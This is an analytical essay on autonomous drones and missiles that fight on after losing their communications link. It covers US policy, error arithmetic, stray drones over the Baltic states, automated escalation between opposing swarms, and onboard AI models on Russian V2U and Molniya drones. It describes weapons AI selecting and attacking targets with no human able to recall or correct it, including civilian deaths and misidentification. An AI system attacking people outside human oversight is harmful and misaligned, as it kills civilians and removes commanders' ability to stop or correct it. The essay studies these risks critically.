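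Authority given in advance allows an attack to go ahead after contact with the leadership is lost. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. British prime ministers still write letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. In both cases a human officer could weigh the instructions against the situation, whereas a drone can only check whether its preset conditions hold.

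Choosing what a drone does when it loses its link settles much of the dilemma. Returning favours "never", and continuing to search favours "always". The right balance depends on how serious each failure would be. If a $500 drone turns back unnecessarily, the army usually loses a little money and one opportunity. If a ship's missile defence wrongly holds fire, the crew may die. Attack drones should therefore generally lean toward "never", though the argument is weaker when the target is about to fire.

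Unauthorized attacks are harder to rule out with drones than with nuclear weapons because there are far more drones. A state can guard each of its nuclear warheads, but Petraeus and Flanagan's estimate for Ukraine is 200,000 drones a month. If those drones could choose their own targets and one in 10,000 made an unauthorized attack, there would be 20 such attacks a month.

### The American rule on lost links

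The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and attack any target that an operator had not already selected.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two texts and criticized several other deletions, including that of a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties, but did not mention this one.

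Much of the old rule still applies through the definitions and the review process. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its designers did not intend it to act as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A drone built to start choosing targets when jammed therefore normally needs senior approval. Combatant commanders may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work that way without the same approval.

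Still, the deletion weakened the rule. The 2012 text required engineers to design specifically for a broken link, while the 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Suppose a drone loses its link and its tracking software mistakenly switches from the chosen truck to a bus. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. The general testing requirements still apply, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it no longer specifies what a semi-autonomous weapon must not do under those conditions.

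If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must still break off or get further input from an operator. Without a link, it can only break off. The directive sets no maximum time or area.

These rules may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one as of early December. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out AI weapons that operate without a link, unless limits programmed before launch count as corrective action.

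A Senate committee's draft defence bill raises the same difficulty. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or terminate their attacks, which they cannot do by radio after the link has failed. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee probably did not mean to ban every weapon that can work out of contact. If the bill passes, the Pentagon will have to work out whether an automatic shutdown satisfies the requirement.

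### Twelve vehicles an hour

Suppose a drone searching a road meets 12 protected vehicles an hour, such as ambulances, buses and farm trucks, and its software mistakes 1 percent of them for targets. If it can attack repeatedly, the expected number of wrongful attacks is:

protected vehicles per hour × error rate × hours

The expected number of wrongful attacks is 12 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.06 in a half-hour mission, or about one in every 17 such missions, and 0.72 in a six-hour mission. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the longer mission gives it twelve times as many chances to make a mistake.

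| Conditions | Half an hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 protected vehicles an hour, 1% error | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| 12 protected vehicles an hour, 5% error | 0.30 | 3.60 |
| 2 protected vehicles an hour, 1% error | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Time and area are the commander's most dependable limits because the commander can set them directly. The software's error rate is an estimate from tests, and snow, dust or a new kind of ambulance can make the real rate much higher. Even if the real rate is 5 percent instead of 1, a half-hour mission has fewer expected wrongful attacks than a six-hour mission at 1 percent.

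A limit on the number of attacks helps less. A drone with a single warhead can make at most one wrongful attack, but if it searched for six hours without meeting a real target, it would still have a just over 50% chance of attacking a protected vehicle. A short time limit for each drone doesn't protect people from a large fleet. A hundred drones that each searched for half an hour under these conditions would make six wrongful attacks on average. If they all ran the same software, the mistakes might come in clusters, because whatever caused one drone to make an error would affect the others too.

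A time limit does not make each attack more accurate. Suppose the drone also meets one real target an hour and recognizes 70 percent of them. In half an hour it would make an average of 0.35 correct attacks and 0.06 wrongful ones, so about one attack in seven would be wrongful. That share would be the same after six hours. Moving the search to the road with two protected vehicles an hour would cut the share to about one in 36. Choosing an area with fewer protected vehicles therefore reduces both the number of wrongful attacks and their share of all attacks.

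Twelve half-hour missions would add up to the same 0.72 wrongful attacks as one six-hour mission, unless someone checked the road and the earlier results before each launch. A time limit helps mainly by returning the decision to a person who may have learned something new.

### Whether this is human control

Horowitz argues in War on the Rocks that this counts as human control because the commander chose the limits before launch and is accountable for the result. Artillery fire also meets that standard, even though officers order it on areas where they cannot see everyone.

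The argument depends on the commander following the rules on testing and authorization, but armed forces do not always follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

Even when a commander decides carefully, the scene changes afterward. If reconnaissance shows the road empty at launch, and protected vehicles then arrive at random at an average of 12 an hour, the chance that none has arrived is 37 percent after five minutes and about one in 400 after half an hour. The commander might know how much traffic to expect and judge the risk acceptable, but that means accepting a rate of mistakes without deciding whether to attack the particular bus that arrives.

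Targets move as well. In the *Just Security* example of the scattered tank formation, a tank driving at 18 km/h could have gone 6 km in any direction in the twenty minutes since the scouts saw it, so the drones might have to search 113 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area would be 28 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the delay, and a larger area makes the drones more likely to find something the commander never considered. If their attack then broke the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

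The ICRC's limits on target, time and place deal with these changes by confining autonomous weapons to settings where little should change. The road with 12 protected vehicles an hour would not meet the requirement that no civilians be present, even for a one-minute mission.

The ICRC's limits are much stricter than the US directive, which lets commanders decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable within the law. They would also exclude some of the uses that armies most want. A civilian truck that an army has hired to carry ammunition can be a lawful target, but under the ICRC's limits an autonomous drone could not attack it, because the truck is not military by nature. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon sets a maximum time or area, so a commander would still have to judge whether the time was short enough and the area small enough.

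Artillery is a useful standard for that judgment. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, close to where someone aimed it. A commander has roughly comparable control over a drone that searches a small, recently observed area for a few minutes, provided its software is reliable and its navigation works. The commander has less control if the drone searches a busy road for six hours, because he or she cannot know what it will find.

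## What is lost when a weapon cannot be called back

A commander who sends a weapon beyond radio contact can no longer recall it if a ceasefire begins or the plan changes, or abort its attack if a child walks up to the target. If the weapon also searches for its own target, the commander can't predict what it will find. Armies have always used shells and arrows that they couldn't call back or stop after firing. They have much less experience with weapons that also stay in the air for hours and may find targets no one predicted.

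### Shells, missiles and searching drones

Nobody can recall an artillery shell or a ballistic missile either, but both fly to a point that someone chose, and little can change before they arrive.

Flight time determines how many weapons are beyond reach when an order changes. If an army launches them at a steady rate, the number in the air at any moment is:

launches per hour × hours from launch to attack

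| Weapon | Time from launch to attack | In the air at ten launches an hour | What the commander knows at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1.5 minutes | 0.25 | The point of impact |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 5 minutes | 0.8 | The point of impact |
| Long-range attack drone | 5 hours | 50 | The point of impact, if navigation works |
| Harpy in its autonomous mode | up to 9 hours | up to 90 | The search area and the type of target |

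If a ceasefire starts at midnight, gunners can fire until a couple of minutes before. Crews launching nine-hour munitions would have to stop at three in the afternoon or set each weapon to disarm itself at midnight. But if leaders don't agree on the ceasefire until eleven in the evening, up to 80 munitions could still be searching for targets when it begins.

Governments have stopped attacks during a ceasefire by recalling crewed aircraft. On 24 June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran began, Israel sent aircraft to retaliate for Iranian missile fire. After Donald Trump telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel hit one radar site and called off the rest of the attack.

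Uncrewed weapons can come back too. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that in November Latvia launched an interceptor drone against an intruder, and the interceptor returned to its launch site. The armed forces did not explain whether someone had called it off or it had failed to find the intruder.

The ability to abort a strike is useful only if a person sees the problem in time to act. In April 1999 an American crew was steering a bomb by its video picture toward a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came onto the bridge. The crew saw it too late to turn the bomb away. They then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died, even though the crew had a working link throughout.

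An army that gives up the ability to abort a strike therefore loses very little if it does so only during terminal guidance, but much more if it does so at launch. Suppose someone walks up to a parked truck every ten minutes on average. If a drone flies without its pilot for the last 22 seconds, as it can with the TFL-1 guidance module, the chance that someone arrives in that time is under 4 percent. If it flies without its pilot for an entire half-hour flight, the chance is 95 percent.

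### Hitting the wrong ship

Anti-ship missiles have long used their own seekers to select the final target. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The warships launched chaff, strips of metal that produce false radar echoes, and the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying supplies and military helicopters for the British, was hit instead. Twelve people died. Hitting the ship helped Argentina, but neither side had chosen it as a target.

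In July 2016 a Taiwanese navy crew launched a supersonic anti-ship missile by mistake during a drill in port. It flew about 75 km toward China in roughly two minutes, homed in on a Taiwanese fishing boat and killed the captain. A recall command would have let the crew correct their mistake, and an abort command would have saved the captain if anyone had been able to see the boat in time.

A weapon that cannot be called back can hit the people who launched it. In October 1944 the last torpedo fired by the American submarine USS *Tang* ran in a circle and sank the submarine, killing 78 of its crew.

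All of these weapons had minutes at most in which to go wrong. Long-range drones have hours.

### Stray drones over Finland and the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone attacks on Russia's Baltic oil ports, and some drones ended up in neighbouring countries. Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) gives a timeline. On 25 March one hit a chimney at the Auvere power station in Estonia. On 7 May another exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, and damaged four empty tanks. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister both resigned within a week, after a dispute over how slowly the country had deployed its anti-drone defences. On 15 May Finnish authorities told 1.8 million people around Helsinki to stay indoors. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers both Russian and Ukrainian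 drones from the start of 2025 to May 2026.

The Finnish authorities investigated four of the Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, and concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). Nobody was hurt. A crosswind of 10 metres per second would carry a drone that had lost its position 36 km sideways in an hour, which is farther than the distance of about 30 km between the Russian port of Ust-Luga and Estonia.

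Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* points out that the strays were a small share of the hundreds of drones Ukraine had sent toward north-western Russia. The German foundation also thinks that Russian jamming usually causes navigation errors, and that claims of Russia systematically taking over and redirecting drones are probably exaggerated.

These incidents are good evidence of what can happen when nobody can correct or stop a weapon, but weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because people had apparently chosen the targets and the navigation failed.

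Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, wants Ukraine to fit its drones with "kill switches" that destroy them remotely and automatically if they go off course, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). Jamming makes this difficult because a remote command needs a link, and an automatic switch works only if the drone can detect that it is off course. A drone with a false position may calculate that it is on course. The switch would work better if the drone could compare its satellite position with an independent estimate, for example from pictures of the ground, and disarm itself when the two disagreed. Disarming would also have to be reliable. DW reports that one of the drones in Finland crashed with an unexploded warhead, which had to be blown up.

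A remote switch also gives the enemy something to attack. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, worries that Russia could take control of Ukrainian drones and send them toward civilians. Nuclear missiles raise the same problem. Test missiles can be destroyed by remote command if they veer off course, but operational American nuclear missiles can't, partly for fear that an enemy might learn the code.

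If the owner can't stop a stray drone, the country it is flying over has to. Finnish fighter pilots identified one as Ukrainian and held their fire, according to Militarnyi's *Two Drones Crash in Finland, Reportedly Ukrainian*. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that fighters made two failed attempts over Lithuania to shoot down one of at least four drones that entered Baltic airspace one night in November.

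### The same mistake in every drone

People make many of their mistakes separately. Drones that run identical software can all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones a day, and on average ten of them attack something they shouldn't. If the errors are independent, nearly every day will bring between one and 20 wrongful attacks. Now suppose all 1,000 share a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, such as the first snowfall after the drones were trained on summer pictures. If those conditions occur on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but the army would typically see 99 days with no wrongful attacks and one day with 1,000. A 30-day trial would miss the flaw about three times out of four.

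Real fleets would fall between these extremes, because drones see different scenes even on the same day. But a commander can't tell from a low average error rate how bad the worst day could be, and without a link nobody can stop the attacks when the first reports come in.

Shared flaws also weaken double-checking. If two people each miss 10 percent of mistakes independently, both will miss only 1 percent, but two copies of a program that misses 10 percent will miss the same 10 percent when given the same images.

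People's errors aren't fully independent either. Aboard the *Vincennes*, one sailor's false identification shaped how others saw the airliner, and Ramos's snipers and machine gunners in Khowst confirmed each other's error. But when drones share software, engineers can correct a known flaw in the whole fleet with one update, while an army would have to retrain its pilots one by one. Until the flaw is fixed, the army could limit the damage by flying drones with different programs.

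The Rēzekne depot may be an example of a shared error, because Latvian police found that two drones had hit it. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drones had early forms of AI that search for pre-programmed targets, and that they might have mistaken the depot's tanks for the ones they were meant to hit. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, had already told PBS that the two drones examined were not the kind that choose their own targets. She gave no details because the findings are classified, Schifrin and Kopelev report in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*.

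The drones could have come down on the same oil depot without AI. If they were following the same programmed route and received the same false satellite signals, both could have strayed the same distance in the same direction and hit the depot by coincidence. With or without AI, their errors were probably connected, because two drones drifting at random would be very unlikely to hit the same place.

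### When both sides automate

If the other side also has automated weapons, each side's software reacts to the other's, and neither side can test beforehand how the two programs will interact because neither has the other's code.

This problem is central to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer. They imagine two opposing swarms close together during a political crisis. Each has to react to signs of attack within a split second or risk being destroyed before it can fire. One swarm's program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other's fires back, and a war begins without anyone having decided to start it.

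They compare this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight reflected from clouds or a training tape loaded by accident looked like a nuclear attack. People had time to check, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Automated forces that gain their advantage from speed would give up that time.

Altmann and Sauer give the civilian example of a biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times. Each rule was reasonable by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in 52 rounds.

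The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose one side answers each attack with 1.2 times the force it suffered, and the other with 0.9 times. Since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, the fighting grows by 8 percent a round and doubles after nine rounds. Leaders have about two months to notice and stop it before it doubles if a round takes a week, but only a minute and a half if a round takes ten seconds. When the product is below one, the exchange dies out at any speed, so limiting the force of each response matters as much as slowing it down.

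The usual warning is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Trading programs helped to push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in one heavily traded contract helped to end the slide, and exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices. Scharre points out that war has no circuit breakers, and Altmann and Sauer explain that this is because no authority stands above states to impose a pause. An explosion also cannot be cancelled afterwards, as those trades were.

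But the analogy also exaggerates the danger in some ways. Trading programs can place thousands of orders a second in a single market, while drones have to fly to their targets and most can attack only once. A clash between two swarms would therefore end when the drones ran out, unless people launched more weapons or had connected other forces to the same automatic rules. An accidental battle is thus much easier to imagine than an accidental war. The fighting could still kill enough people in its first few minutes to make leaders choose war, and the risk is greater if the swarms threaten nuclear forces.

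Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to keep such swarms apart and forbid their use against nuclear weapons. They doubt that states would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a ban. They also acknowledge that this kind of escalation requires both sides to have such weapons.

Weapons that cannot be recalled complicate the end of a war as well as its beginning. CNAS (2021) warns that at machine speed people might lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war. If one side's weapons keep attacking after a ceasefire, the other side has to decide whether its enemy is lying or unable to reach its weapons.

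### RAND's wargame

RAND tested some of these ideas with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Japanese researcher Junichi Fukuda recounts the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

China first announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that helped direct Chinese forces, with little effect. American and Japanese warships then exercised around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

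China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft, China shot them down. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the first deaths. China answered with a massive missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

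RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account offers little support for this. The riskiest automatic setting, on the missile defences, provoked nothing, and people decided to sink the submarine. His account gives more support to two other explanations. The players couldn't interpret a move that a machine had recommended, and China treated attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as minor, but the allies did not.

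RAND also found that players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their weapons. Such a signal makes a threat more credible by making an accident more likely. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

RAND considered escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as was mostly the case for the allies. It considered escalation most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to attack, which was closer to China's position. But the allies' caution also left China to choose when to escalate.

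A single game can show one way a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is. Different players might have ignored the blockade or spared the submarine. People also escalate crises without AI, so the game would be stronger evidence if RAND had repeated the scenario with ordinary crewed forces.

### Whether armies will restrain themselves

One objection is that armed forces don't want weapons they can't control. Altmann and Sauer partly agree, writing that armies have a reason to keep people in the decision because automated weapons could kill their own side's soldiers faster than anyone could intervene. After Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire. Russia also appears to have switched off the Lancet drone's AI guidance when it performed badly.

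In both cases, though, the army discovered the problem by using the weapon. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, predicts that many American projects will never reach the field, but also warns that over-eager adoption could put systems into use before their operators understand how they fail. An army losing a war may accept that risk knowingly.

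Self-interest also protects an army's own soldiers better than it protects people in neighbouring countries. Few in an army will keep defending a weapon that kills their own side's soldiers, but a weapon that strays across a border mostly harms someone else. Ukraine depends on the goodwill of Estonia and Latvia, and it apologized to them and offered to send experts. It still kept attacking the Baltic ports, because the value of the attacks to Ukraine outweighed the harm from stray weapons. A state that needed its neighbours less would have even less reason to stop.

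An army's self-interest in safe weapons protects least against accidental escalation. Any exercise can reveal a risk of friendly fire, but a dangerous interaction with an enemy's software may not appear until a real crisis. An army with an excellent safety record can therefore still not know how its weapons will behave in that crisis.

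## AI models that run on the weapon

A weapon out of contact can act only on the software it carries. On drones in 2026, this is usually a small neural network that picks out vehicles and other objects in camera images. It runs on a computer that costs from about fifty to a few hundred dollars. Once the drone has lost its link, neither the army that launched it nor the company that made the software can correct it.

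### Small networks on cheap chips

Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1 guidance module, told NPR that his software is "very different" from the data-centre AI behind Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and from the AI that drives a Tesla. He called his drones "just sort of calculators".

AI models that run on weapons do a narrower job than large language models. A typical example is YOLOv5, an object detector that anyone can download for free. It takes one picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software discards low-scoring boxes and passes the rest to the pilot's screen, to a tracker or, on an autonomous weapon, to the program that decides what to attack. The small versions of YOLOv5 have a few million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large language models have billions.

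Limits on power, heat and memory keep the networks small. Video usually arrives at about 30 pictures a second, so the network has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. On a drone that needs 500 watts to fly, a 15-watt computer would shorten the flight by about 3 percent, while a single 700-watt data-centre processor would shorten it by more than half, even without counting its weight. The computer also has to shed its heat without heavy cooling equipment, and it slows down if it gets too hot.

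Some tasks need very little computing power. According to a November 2026 study of Russian autonomous weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology site AIN, a credit-card-sized board such as the Raspberry Pi 4 can navigate by pictures of the ground and follow a target that an operator has chosen. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile already navigates by pictures with a 25-megahertz processor, in a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful board, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is sold for civilian robots.

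Ukraine has chosen many small models over one large one. According to Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, the team behind Avengers, the defence ministry's video-analysis program, found that models specialized in one kind of footage were more accurate than a single comprehensive model. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height, then train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system. Small models are also quick to retrain and can run on modules costing $50 to $100. But a model trained for one camera and one kind of scene is less able to handle a change in either.

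### Could a drone carry a language model?

Investigators who opened recovered Russian drones have described image-recognition software, but no language models or vision-language models (which can answer questions about a picture in words). Armies rarely publish what software their drones run, so this doesn't prove that no army has fielded such a model. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia adapts language models that anyone can download, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military applications, but the neural networks it describes aboard drones are for vision.

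The hardware is no longer the main obstacle. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and would fit on many Jetson Orin modules. But it would be slow, because the processor has to read nearly all the parameters to produce each fragment of a word. Reading 100 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most about 29 fragments a second. A one-sentence description would take roughly a second, in which a drone flying at 80 km/h covers 22 metres. That is too slow for steering but might be fast enough to check once whether a vehicle is an ambulance.

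An army does not need the largest AI models to automate an attack. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia got ahead in this field by investing in narrow uses of machine learning, while lagging in the largest models.

### What investigators found in the V2U

The V2U, a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, has attracted more attention than any other Russian drone. Ukrainian military intelligence described its parts in June 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a single satellite-navigation module and a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that could let an operator fly the drone over the mobile phone network. The intelligence service assumed that the drone navigates mainly by comparing its camera picture with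 stored photographs.

CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have approved their attacks in flight. The evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets is the missing modem combined with a computer powerful enough to search for them and, reportedly, a YOLOv5 network trained to do so. The missing modem alone would not be enough evidence, because a drone without one could be flying to fixed coordinates.

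Accounts of how the V2U behaves in combat are weaker evidence. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that in May 2025 Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio expert, reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived toward cars and people in its market. CSIS describes what appears to be the same attack as a group of drones leaving their planned mission and choosing targets together. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so operators may have been steering or at least watching. CSIS also thinks the drones may recognize one another by coloured markings on their wings, but it calls this an inference.

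Analysts disagree about whether Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone. CSIS's study of Russia concludes that the country has "likely fielded" one, but Bondar and Mande wrote for CSIS in July 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board and that the V2U came closest. In June 2025, Stepanenko described a drone that matches the V2U and could reportedly strike without an operator's approval. Russia was said to be launching 30 to 50 of them a day, but she regarded these flights as tests. Calibre Defence considered it unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

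The last two positions are partly compatible. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone is given a goal and then plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A V2U that followed a route loaded by its crew and then attacked a truck it had found would not meet that definition, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

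More evidence came from the Molniya, a much cheaper Russian drone. The mass-produced version has only simple terminal guidance, which follows an object without identifying it, according to CSIS. On 3 July 2026 DSnews reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia. The attack on the petrol station there, which killed three people, came three days later.

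Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator. The data on the computer were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the stored terrain pictures and the code that listed the kinds of target the drone could recognize. These findings come from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people.

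According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the crew had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software was trained to find propane tanks once it arrived. If so, a person chose the site and the drone chose where to strike within it. This is a much smaller step toward autonomy than letting a drone search a road for any truck. Headlines called the drone fully autonomous, but the US directive might treat it as semi-autonomous.

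The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks, so the deaths are not evidence that it mistook one object for another. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered past the building or broken off the attack. But whoever programmed the route had already decided to attack a place where civilians buy fuel.

Ukraine is working on similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. LB.ua reports that the Bumblebee drones made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat can pick out a target from a database and work with or without a pilot.

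### Who can switch a model off

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Every request reaches them over a network, so the provider can keep records, refuse a request, replace a faulty version or close a customer's account. An onboard model is a copy of the trained parameters, or weights, stored in the drone's memory. It needs no connection to the provider, so the provider can't see the drone's sensor data or stop the drone.

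The pilot of a drone with an onboard AI model keeps control until the communications link fails, but the model's provider loses control much earlier, when it hands over a usable copy of the weights.

Models that run on the weapon also take longer to correct. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognizes aircraft by sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect recordings, and then they update every station remotely. When drones fly out of contact, engineers can update only those still on the ground.

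Software locks can limit who uses or copies a model. The VGI-9 guidance system requires a PIN before each mission, and Ukrainian companies encrypt their models so that Russia can't easily copy them from captured drones, but neither measure lets anyone stop a drone in flight. A provider could also require the customer to renew a key each month for the model to load, but a customer who has the unencrypted weights can run them in other software that doesn't check the key.

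Companies give up control of a model when they publish its weights. If Russia adapts a downloaded copy of Llama, its American developer, Meta, can't take that copy back. Nvidia has a similar problem with its chips. The Insider reports that the company denies selling Jetson modules in Russia and can't track them after resale. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

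A provider that offers its model only from the cloud can still refuse a request, whatever its contract permits the customer to do. But it has to notice the misuse first, and it can't withdraw a target list that the model has already produced. If the model runs on servers the army controls, the provider may have little more power than if it had handed over the weights. A drone that has lost its link can't use a cloud model, which gives armed forces a strong reason to ask for a copy they can install.

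Armies also have reason to dislike depending on a company. Bondar and Mande want the US military to own its orchestration software, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". Russia's loss of Starlink showed how much damage such a decision can do. But an army that removes a company's power to switch off the software also removes a check on how the army uses it.

### Limits built in before launch

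Because no one can intervene, engineers have to build the limits into the weapon. Timers and map boundaries still leave room for mistakes, and a boundary is less reliable if the drone navigates by camera. Calibre Defence points out that computer vision can be unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. Snow or fog can also obscure the images the drone uses both to navigate and to recognize its target, so it may cross the boundary when it is most likely to misidentify what it finds.

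Engineers can also make the drone hold fire unless the network's score is above a threshold, say 0.9. At best, a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of being right only in scenes like the ones used to check the scores. Suppose half the vehicles in the test pictures were military, and nine out of ten vehicles with a score of 0.9 were military. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by nine. On a road with 20 civilian vehicles for every military one, the odds rise from 1 to 20 to 9 to 20, which is a probability of only 31 percent. A 90 percent probability on that road would require a score of about 0.994.

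Checking several pictures before attacking gives limited protection against error. Thirty pictures taken within one second are nearly identical, so a network that mistakes a tractor for a tank in the first will probably do so in the rest.

Testing can reveal some of these errors before launch. The Avengers team keeps a separate set of pictures that it never uses for training, including tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. The number of pictures needed depends on how rare the mistakes must be. To be 95 percent confident that a model mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, testers would have to show it about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without an error. Ukrainian companies retrain their models often to keep up with new camouflage and decoys, and strictly speaking, each new version needs to be tested again.

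### When the scene is unlike the training data

Even a perfect test result applies only to scenes like those in the test. In 2022, for example, the Avengers team trained models on video from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were passing. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, and the team had to work with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at other angles, sizes and resolutions. The old models became much less useful. Analysts were there to notice the problem, but when a drone searches without a link, nobody can see that its model is out of date.

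A detector can also assign only the labels it has. Those of the Ukrainian targeting system ZIR include tanks, artillery, trucks, infantry, civilian cars and minivans. If such a list has no entry for ambulances, the software will label an ambulance as a truck or a minivan, or miss it. It may still give the wrong label a high confidence score, as neural networks often do with kinds of objects that were not in their training data.

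Even a network that labels every van correctly could be unable to distinguish the ones it is allowed to attack. Both armies use civilian vehicles to reach the front, and Calibre Defence doubts that a drone could identify which ones carry soldiers unless it detected people in uniform getting in.

Engineers can add a second check that compares each picture with the training data and holds fire if the two differ too much. This might flag unfamiliar pictures after the first snowfall, but it won't flag a van full of civilians on an ordinary road, because that picture resembles the training data. The check would also make the drone refuse many valid targets, since burnt fields, ruined streets and improvised armour keep creating scenes that the training data doesn't include. An enemy could cause more refusals with paint and netting.

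An army with plenty of cheap drones may therefore decide to do without such caution. Molfar and AIN argue that large numbers of drones make up for an error rate of 25 percent. That is true if the errors are misses. If each drone has an independent 25 percent chance of missing, three drones sent at one target will all miss less than 2 percent of the time. But if the errors are attacks on the wrong object, sending more drones produces more of them, about 25 for every hundred attacks.

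## Whether one side's autonomy forces the other to follow

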